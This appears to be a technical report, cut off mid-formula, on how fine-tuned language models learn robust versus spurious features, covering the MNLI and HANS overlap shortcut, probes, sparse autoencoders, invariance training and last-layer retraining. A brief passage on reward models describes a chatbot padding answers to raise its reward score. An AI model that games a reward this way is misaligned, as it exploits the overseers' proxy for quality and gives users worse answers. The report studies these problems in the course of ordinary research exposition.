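# Robust and spurious features in fine-tuned language models, and what comparing models can show about them

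## Features, fine-tuning and model variants

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first on a very large body of text and then on a smaller set of labelled examples of one task. During fine-tuning, it comes to rely on features, which are properties of the text that help predict the right label. Robust features still predict the right label in other kinds of text, while spurious features predict it in the training examples but not in other kinds of text. A model can score well on an ordinary test using either type, so researchers look for other ways to tell them apart. One proposal is to compare several variants of a model to see which features appear in all of them.

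### A task with a shortcut in it

Much of the research on this problem uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced a large data set for this task, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that could be either (neutral). The corpus has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training.

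McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models could do well on MNLI without working out what the sentences mean. A model can get many pairs right by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule fails when the hypothesis is the premise with two nouns swapped, because the words are the same but the meaning is usually different.

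| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer from the overlap rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment | non-entailment |

The MNLI training set contains little evidence against the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

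HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set for finding out whether models have learned the overlap rule or either of two narrower versions of it. Under one, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced." Under the other, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept." For each of the three rules, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

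The four models in the study scored well on MNLI. On HANS, they were almost always correct where the rules give the right answer, but usually scored below 10% where the rules fail. People did about equally well in both cases. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but got 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others right, and three expert annotators averaged 97%.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, the strongest of those four models, gave 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where full word overlap misleads. Newer and larger model families do better but still have the problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports baseline scores of 39.2% for a LLaMA model and 45.1% for a Qwen model on the non-entailment half of HANS, both below the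 50% that guessing would give. Those two models were trained on only a small part of MNLI, so their scores do not show how they would perform after training on the full set.

### How such a model comes about

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In pretraining, its main task is to predict hidden words in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until it does this well. Fine-tuning starts from those weights. For MNLI, researchers add a small classifier with three outputs on top of BERT and adjust the weights of both by training on the labelled pairs, typically for three passes through the data.

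The standard small version, BERT-base, has twelve layers, which process the text one after another. BERT is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers are called activations, and BERT-base has 768 of them per word or word fragment after each layer. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers therefore look in the activations for information the model has extracted from a sentence.

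Training uses randomness in at least two places, to set the initial values of any weights trained from scratch and to order the examples. A random number generator determines both, starting from a number called the random seed. Two runs with different seeds produce different models even if the rest of the procedure is the same.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution tests, whose examples are new but come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution tests, whose examples come from a different source. MNLI's usual development set is in-distribution and HANS is out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution tests vary widely in how far they depart from the training data. MNLI also has a "mismatched" test set, drawn from five genres that are absent from training. ESIM, a recurrent network that predates BERT,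 scored 72.1% on it, against 72.3% on the familiar genres. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both sets under much the same instructions, so a regularity that comes from the way people write hypotheses can survive a change of genre, whereas HANS is designed to remove it.

### Properties of the text and directions in the model

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature, and the argument about robustness depends on both. An input feature is a property of the text that anyone can check without examining a model, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. An internal feature is something in the activations that responds to a property of the input. Researchers have used this second sense for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in learned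 dictionaries and nodes in a circuit.

The 768 activations for a word are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. Suppose that points for high-overlap pairs tend to lie further along some direction in this space than points for low-overlap pairs. That direction then serves as an internal feature for overlap, and a point's projection onto it (how far along the direction the point falls) measures how strongly the model represents overlap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this using a direction for "furriness". The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models generally store properties in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

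A model can have an internal feature that makes no difference to its answer. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point in general, and the HANS results suggest an example. Earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires some distinction between subject and object. Yet the fine-tuned BERT of McCoy and colleagues scored 0% on sentence pairs that differ only in a swap of subject and object. They concluded that the model most likely had the information, and that training on MNLI had not taught it how to apply it. Some definitions exclude such features. Barez and colleagues, for example, require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. A definition without this requirement is more practical for comparing models, because finding a direction and showing that the output depends on it take separate experiments.

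### Two instruments for finding internal features

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To look for word overlap in layer 8, a researcher runs a few thousand sentence pairs through the model, records the activations at that layer, and labels each pair as full overlap or not. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on the activations and labels, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier has one weight per activation, computes a weighted sum, and predicts full overlap if the sum exceeds a threshold. If it does well on pairs it has not seen, the property is readable from that layer, and the classifier's weights define a direction. Some probes use all layers at once. For seven linguistic tasks, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe that learns a weight for each layer together with the classifier.

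A probe with enough freedom can reach high accuracy by fitting patterns unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Barez and colleagues recommend this baseline and warn against taking a probe's success as evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a named property. Its purpose is to get around an awkward fact about single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: the model represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions have to share neurons. An SAE tries to undo the sharing by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe two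 steps: the SAE encodes an activation vector *x* and then decodes it. With *E* for the encoder matrix, *D* for the decoder matrix, and *b* and *c* for constant offsets, the steps are

$$z = \sigma(xE + b), \quad \hat{x} = zD + c$$

Here *z* is a list of numbers, usually several times longer than *x*, and σ is a function that helps to keep most of them at zero. Each position in *z* is a latent. Its column in the encoder matrix determines which activations switch it on, and its row in the decoder matrix is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction *x̂* when it is on. The two matrices and the offsets come from training, which in the basic version minimises

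$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large values in *z*, which pushes towards few active latents, and λ sets their relative weight.

This objective doesn't include word overlap or any other named property, so latents have no labels. Each is a candidate for an internal feature, and its meaning still has to be established. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, which again shows only correlation. They can also set a latent to zero and measure how the model's output changes. Liu and Deng did this in two language models for latents whose decoder directions favour a recognisable group of words. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing such a latent shifted the model's score for its top word more than removing another latent of matched size. But only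 about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models met their criterion for such a word group, and they set the cut-offs themselves.

### Variants, from near to far

The variants that differ least from a given model are those fine-tuned with a different random seed. In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI from identical pretrained weights. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples varied, yet the copies differed widely on parts of HANS. Such copies share their architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning data and settings, and largely even the coordinates of their internal representations. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) fed the output of one copy's early layers into another's later layers without any translation, and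 lost almost no accuracy on MNLI.

Models pretrained with different seeds do not share that common origin. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base from scratch 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. The PolyPythias collection offers ten runs at each of five sizes, for models that generate text from left to right. Two runs of the same size share their architecture, source texts and training recipe, but their neurons do not correspond. Neuron 5 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, so a researcher has to align the two spaces before comparing directions.

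Changing the training method changes which features training favours, in addition to the random variation between runs. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. The resulting model did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version also differ in this way. Models that differ in training method have the same architecture and often the same pretrained starting point. Sellam and colleagues call a comparison paired when both models come from the same pretrained checkpoint, so that the checkpoint's quirks affect both. Such a pair may well have more similar weights than two separate pretraining runs, but it counts as more distant here because the two models' training favours different features.

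Model variants that differ in size usually come from one family and share the same general design. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights) and were all trained on the same collection of documents. Their activation vectors generally differ in length, so they can't be compared number by number. The models also seldom differ only in size. For example, Brown and colleagues point out that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model differs from the family's pattern in some architectural details.

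Variants with different architectures have the least in common. The difference can be small, such as another activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output), or complete. The original HANS study tested four models: a network that ignores word order, ESIM (which processes words in sequence), a network that receives the grammatical tree of each sentence, and BERT. They shared little beyond the task and the MNLI training pairs. BERT had also been pretrained, so McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether its somewhat better HANS scores came from its architecture or from the extra text.

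All four nevertheless failed on HANS in the same direction, as they would if each had learned the overlap rule. Evidently, a feature can recur across very different models and still be a shortcut. Comparing models can still be informative. Brown and colleagues compared the later layers of the fine-tuned BERT copies, using only MNLI sentences. The copies that did best on HANS resembled one another more than they resembled the copies that did worst, but the researchers had needed the HANS scores to sort them into groups beforehand. This leaves open what comparing such models can show about whether a learned feature is robust.

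## What makes a feature robust or spurious

Researchers usually call a feature "spurious" if it helps in training but is unreliable elsewhere, and they seldom define the term more exactly. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) finds several inconsistent definitions in language research. Three definitions matter for comparing models, based on whether a correlation holds in other data, whether the feature influences the right answer, and whether small changes to the input can cancel it. A feature can be robust by one of these definitions and spurious by another.

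### The overlap rule in numbers

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentence pairs, half of them with high word overlap.

| | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 450 | 50 |
| Low overlap | 50 | 450 |

A model that predicts "entailment" when overlap is high and "non-entailment" when it is low gets 900 pairs right, or 90%. On a test set where every pair has high overlap and half are entailments, the same rule predicts "entailment" every time and scores 50%, no better than guessing.

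The rule's score dropped because the proportion of entailments among high-overlap pairs fell from 90% to 50%. The greater share of high-overlap pairs did not cause the drop. If 90% of the pairs in that test set were entailments, the rule would still score 90%.

A rule can be accurate on the training data and still fail on other data. McCoy and colleagues found that the overlap rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. The two narrower rules, for unbroken stretches of words and for complete grammatical units, are each right for about 95%. Each of the three rules is right for only 50% of the pairs in its own part of HANS, because half of those pairs break the rule.

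### A relation that holds in other data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The classifier learns to tell the animals apart by the background, so it fails on a cow standing on a beach.

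To make this exact, they divide the data into environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions. Let Φ(*X*) be whatever a model extracts from an input *X*, and *Y* the label. For the usual loss functions, Φ is invariant if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every two environments *e* and *e′* and every value *h* that occurs in both. In words, the same extracted value must predict the same average label everywhere. Word overlap fails this in the example above, since high overlap means a 90% chance of entailment in one set and 50% in the other.

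An invariant feature can be the weaker predictor in training. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with an example where *X*₁ plus noise gives *Y*, and *Y* plus noise gives *X*₂. The variance of *X*₁ and of the first noise term is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the second noise term always has variance 1. Regressing *Y* on *X*₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but regressing it on *X*₂ alone gives an unstable coefficient, 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Because *X*₂ is the less noisy predictor, a regression on both variables in the first environment still gives it a weight of 0.91 and *X*₁ only 0.09. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mainly on *X*₂ for the same reason, and its predictions would be badly wrong in an environment where something else set the value of *X*₂.

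How strict the definition is depends on which environments are included. A researcher who used only MNLI's genres might find that word overlap is roughly invariant, but after adding HANS would find that it varies.

### A feature the answer depends on

Under the causal definition, a feature is relevant if changing it, and nothing else, would change the right answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "amazing" is causally relevant.

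Correlation and causal relevance can come apart in either direction. If 90% of the pizza reviews are positive and 90% of the sushi reviews negative, the food predicts the sentiment very well without affecting it. For the opposite case, Eisenstein considers negation. Suppose a data set contains these four phrases equally often:

| | Positive adjective | Negative adjective |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | was great (positive) | was disappointing (negative) |
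| "wasn't" | wasn't great (negative) | wasn't disappointing (positive) |

Half of the reviews with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "great". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one flips it.

*Competency Problems* (2021) is stricter and treats every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious, arguing that understanding language means working out how features combine. By that standard, "amazing" is as spurious as "pizza". Eisenstein objects that real data will almost never be free of such correlations, since even his toy grammar avoids them only when three separate frequencies balance exactly. A correlation is therefore a sign that a feature might be spurious, but deciding whether it is requires knowledge of the task.

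The causal and invariance-based definitions usually agree. According to Eisenstein, this is because frequencies, such as how often reviewers praise pizza, change more readily from one source of text to another than the meanings of words do. But they can disagree. A non-causal correlation may hold in every environment anyone tests. A causal feature's correlation can also vary, as when "not" affects the answer but its correlation with contradiction depends on the habits of the people writing the sentences.

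### Features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, have a different danger in mind. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model misclassify it. For a task with labels *y* of +1 and −1, they define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

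$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$$

Let *f* be +1 for high overlap and −1 for low overlap, and let *y* be +1 for entailment and −1 otherwise. In the 1,000 pairs, *y* and *f* agree 900 times and disagree 100 times. The average of *yf* is therefore 0.8, which makes overlap a very useful feature in this set.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

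$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes, usually ones too small for a person to notice. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but does not stay correlated with it under such changes.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers can learn from features of this kind alone. They chose a different class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labeled it as that class. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained on these images scored 63.3% on the unaltered test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. When the researchers instead assigned all images of one class to the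 same new class, so that the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%.

These features are not robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but they need not be spurious in the sense of Arjovsky and colleagues, because their relation to the label holds in new photographs. The green pasture can be robust in the first sense but is spurious in the second. No imperceptible change turns a pasture into a desert, but a model that relies on the background still misclassifies a cow on a beach.

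Later papers dispute how much this account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, and suggests that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial inputs exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights rather than a non-robust feature.

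Adding "not" to a sentence changes very few characters but can reverse its meaning, so researchers have to decide which changes to text count as small. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) allowed changes that preserve meaning. They varied the style, source, sentence order, format or metadata of documents that a language model uses to answer a question. After rewriting a document, they checked that the old and new versions entailed each other. They call all these properties spurious, but found that some of the changes corrected more answers than they made wrong.

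### Necessary and sufficient features

A causally relevant feature may settle the label or only contribute to it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities. Let *F* be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it does not, let *C* be the rest of the text, and let *Y* be the label. Write *Y*₁ for the label the text would have if someone put the feature in, and *Y*₀ for the label it would have if someone replaced the feature with something else. For a label *y* and a context *c*, the probability of necessity is

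$$PN = P(Y_0 \neq y \mid F=1,\ C=c,\ Y=y)$$

This starts from a text that has the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(Y_1 = y \mid F=0,\ C=c,\ Y \neq y)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature would change the label, given a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given a text that has neither. Joshi and colleagues average PN and PS over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

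In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant," the name "Spielberg" is irrelevant to the label. Replacing it with another director's name would leave the review positive, so its probability of necessity (PN) is close to 0. Putting "Spielberg" into a negative review would not make that review positive, so its probability of sufficiency (PS) is also close to 0.

Negation, by contrast, is necessary but not sufficient. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", which is a contradiction. Nobody could determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there, so PN is high. But PS is low, because many hypotheses contain "not" without contradicting their premises. A model goes wrong only if it treats the word as sufficient by itself.

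Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labelling the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the text as an artificial shortcut. They lowered the overlap by replacing words, which usually changes the meaning too. Changing "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor" alters the label, but changing it to "An actor paid the doctor" also lowers the overlap and leaves the label the same. The 0.7 may therefore reflect which words were replaced more than the overlap itself.

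Their definition of spuriousness is also very strict. A feature is completely non-spurious only if adding it produces the label in every context, and they concede that hardly any feature of language would qualify. In practice, they suggest counting a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high.

### Why invariance training suits one case and not the other

Invariance training tries to stop a model from using features whose relation to the label varies. In the practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, training minimises

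$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

*R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, and Φ now stands for the model's whole output. The multiplier *w* stays fixed at 1. The second term is a penalty that is large if making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment. Suppose an inserted word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that predicts the label from this word with 80% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so both add to the penalty, which the model would avoid by ignoring the word.

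Invariant risk minimization (IRM) works well for irrelevant words. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in three ways in each of three text collections, then reversed them in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set. On Amazon book reviews with a word inserted according to the label, ordinary training scored 11.7% on the reversed test and IRM 67.2%. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning would give similar gains. IRM also does no better than ordinary training when the shortcut is equally strong in both training environments, because it relies on that strength varying.

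A model can ignore an irrelevant word without losing useful information, but it can't ignore negation. An artificial task from Joshi and colleagues shows why. A number sequence is labeled 1 if its first two symbols match or it contains the symbol 2, but not both. Suppose half the sequences contain a 2, and the first two symbols match in half of the sequences with a 2 and half of those without. The presence of a 2 is then uncorrelated with the label, but a model that ignored it would be right only half the time.

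The relation between the label and the combination of the two facts is stable here. In principle, IRM could keep that combination, since its definition allows any extracted feature with a stable relation to the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a stronger requirement that rules it out. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to a property *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*, where *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been with *Z* set to *z*. This is the right requirement when *Z* is a director's name, but if *Z* is negation, it would require the same answer for "will grow" and "will not grow".

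Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses access to a necessary feature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data where the feature and the label were independent, then repeatedly deleted the directions in its activations that encoded the feature. After they removed most of the information about word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, whereas removing information about the added exclamation marks made little difference.

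Invariant risk minimization (IRM) may miss a stable relation even where one exists. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear classifier can fail to find the truly invariant solution even with infinitely many training environments, and can perform worse than ordinary training in new environments.

The same distinction affects testing. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same after an irrelevant change, and sensitivity tests, in which a minimal change should flip it. Swapping directors' names is an invariance test, and removing "not" is a sensitivity test.

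### Three properties that share a name

From here on, "robust feature" means a feature whose relation to the correct answer holds when the data changes. Researchers who compare models also use "robust" for properties that have little to do with the label. They may call a feature robust because many model variants have it, which this report calls a recurring feature. They may also call an internal feature robust because it persists when someone perturbs the input or trains the model further.

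The results of the four architectures on HANS suggest that different models learn the overlap rule, even though it fails when the data changes. Relying on word order helps on both MNLI and HANS, but the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned seem to have learned to do this to very different degrees, judging by their HANS scores.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the input is adversarially perturbed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies this definition to single units in the last layer before an image network's final classifier. A unit that responds to green backgrounds could meet the definition and still be a shortcut.

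An internal feature can also disappear even when the property it represents is sound. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representation included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The model had lost its representation of what "movie" means, although the word's meaning had not changed. On a measure of how far the sentiment of the neighbouring words had shifted, "movie" scored 67.4 after this training and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample.

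### A hard case: the length of an answer

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, then train a reward model to predict the choice. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons. Some of those longer answers are better because the extra text fills in a missing step or explains an exception. Others are padded, and people choose them because they look thorough.

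Whether length is invariant depends on the questions and on where the answers come from. The relation may hold across many explanatory questions but not for questions that need only a date. It may also fail when a developer trains a chatbot to score well with the reward model, since padding is then an easy way to raise the score.

Necessity and sufficiency don't determine whether length is robust or spurious either, because nobody can change an answer's length without changing something else. Cutting a needed step from a preferred answer may well reverse the choice, while cutting a repeated sentence probably won't. Adding repetition to a rejected answer should not persuade a careful reader to choose it, but may persuade a hurried one. Whether a model should learn the hurried reader's preference for long answers depends on what the label is meant to measure. If the task is to predict people's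 choices, the preference is part of what the model should learn. If the task is to judge quality, the preference is an error in the labels, and a model that learns it has learned a shortcut.

Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case in product reviews. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful, so enthusiasm affects helpfulness through the added detail. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious only if the property and the part of the text it doesn't affect together contain everything needed to predict the label. The association between enthusiasm and helpfulness doesn't meet this definition because the added detail matters too. They think the analyst should decide, based on the intended application, whether a model should use such an association. Yang and colleagues make a similar exception for a document's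 date, which they treat as spurious for most questions but potentially relevant when the answer changes over time.

"Spurious" therefore describes a feature only in relation to a task and a set of shifts. Word overlap may be robust across the genres of MNLI, but it is spurious once the test data include HANS. Answer length may be robust for predicting which answers annotators choose, but spurious for judging quality when writers can pad their answers. Comparing models cannot determine which task and shifts are meant, so a claim that a feature is spurious has to name them.

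## Telling which features a fine-tuned model uses

Even when word overlap is spurious for the named task and shifts, a given model may or may not rely on it. The weakest claim a researcher can make about a model and a feature is that the feature is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model's decision direction is aligned with the feature. The decision direction is the weighted combination of activations that determines the answer, and it is aligned with a feature if it points partly along that feature's own direction. The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature, meaning that changing only the feature changes the output.

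Many methods for comparing models compare only activations, which can show that a model represents a feature but not that it uses it. For example, a direction for word overlap could appear in every variant of a model even if none of the variants uses it.

### A model with two directions

In a hypothetical model, the last layer has only two activations, *a* and *b*. *a* is +1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and −1 if it doesn't. *b* is +1 if word overlap is high and −1 if it is low. A classifier computes a score from *a* and *b* and outputs "entailment" if the score is positive. The table compares a sound classifier, whose score is *a*, with a shortcut classifier, whose score is 0.2*a* + *b*.

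| Sentence pair | *a* | *b* | Sound classifier | Shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 (wrong) |
| Entailment, low overlap | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.8 (wrong) |
| Non-entailment, low overlap | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |

Both classifiers use the same activations, so a probe can decode overlap perfectly from either model. But reversing the sign of *b* always changes the shortcut classifier's answer and never changes the sound classifier's, so only the shortcut classifier uses overlap. The correct answer is also perfectly decodable from the shortcut model's activations, even though that model gets half of these cases wrong.

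Alignment correctly distinguishes the two classifiers here. The cosine between the classifier's weights and the overlap direction is 0 for the sound classifier and 0.98 for the shortcut classifier. But alignment can fail as a measure when the activations differ in scale. With a score of *a* + 0.2*b*, the cosine is only about 0.2, but if overlap moves *b* between +10 and −10, it adds or subtracts 2 points, which is enough to outweigh *a*. If overlap moves *b* by only 0.01 either way, *a* determines even the shortcut classifier's prediction. In a real network, later layers can also cancel or amplify a direction that an earlier layer contains.

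### Decoding the right feature from a model that gets it wrong

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information about the real task a model still represents after training on data with a shortcut. It used four image data sets and two text data sets, MNLI and CivilComments. In MNLI, the shortcut was a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis, and 76% of the 14,671 training pairs with such a word are contradictions. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, the shortcut was any mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people, which is more common in the toxic comments.

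Researchers usually measure reliance on a shortcut by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples. They group the examples by label and by whether the shortcut is present, so one group might be entailments that contain a negation word. A model that depends on the shortcut does badly in the groups where the shortcut suggests the wrong label, even if its average accuracy is high.

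Izmailov and colleagues used a procedure called deep feature reweighting. They trained the model in the ordinary way, threw away its last layer and froze everything below. They then ran held-out examples, the same number from each group, through the frozen layers and trained a new linear classifier on the resulting activations. They repeated this on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the classifiers' weights. For BERT, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.6% on MNLI and from 61.0% to 78.8% on CivilComments.

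The two-direction model explains why this can work. In balanced data, high overlap is as common among non-entailments as among entailments, so *b* doesn't help predict the label and the new classifier puts its weight on *a*. The activations are frozen, so they must already have contained the information, and the original last layer gave it too little weight.

A control experiment suggests that the new classifier did not learn the task from the held-out examples alone. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a BERT that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the same procedure gave 73.8%. The negation shortcut also became easier to decode, from 69.9% to 83.6%. Because fine-tuning made both the sound feature and the shortcut easier to decode, a rise in decodability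 can't show which of them the model depends on.

The researchers also applied the procedure to models trained with group distributionally robust optimisation, which adjusts the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. Before retraining, these models did much better than ordinary ones on most data sets. Afterwards, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that such methods mostly improve the weights in the last layer and do little to improve the features beneath it.

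Later work has changed the explanation of why last-layer retraining helps. Some researchers had found gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. If so, the majority groups would dominate that point and bias the last layer, whereas held-out examples, which don't collapse, would allow a better boundary. Their experiments didn't support this. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of four data sets, and the new last layer approached the predicted boundary extremely slowly.

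Retraining improved greatly on the original model when the groups were better balanced than in training, but gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues argue that methods that seem to work without balancing the groups in fact improve the balance indirectly. In CivilComments, for example, giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, without looking at group mentions, raises the smallest group's share from about 5% to about 19%. Another method gives more weight to examples on which the original model did badly, and these come disproportionately often from the groups where the shortcut misleads.

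Retraining the last layer can't identify a shortcut by itself, because someone has to supply data in which the shortcut no longer works, and that usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. If retraining succeeds, it shows what a new classifier can do with the model's activations. The evidence that the original model depended on the shortcut is its poor accuracy on the group where it does worst. If retraining fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

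### Comparing the label's direction with the shortcut's

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop, proposes a measure of alignment called correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE). At a given layer, Singh trains one linear probe to predict the task label and another to predict whether the shortcut is present. If *w*ₗ and *w*ₛ are the weights of the two probes, then

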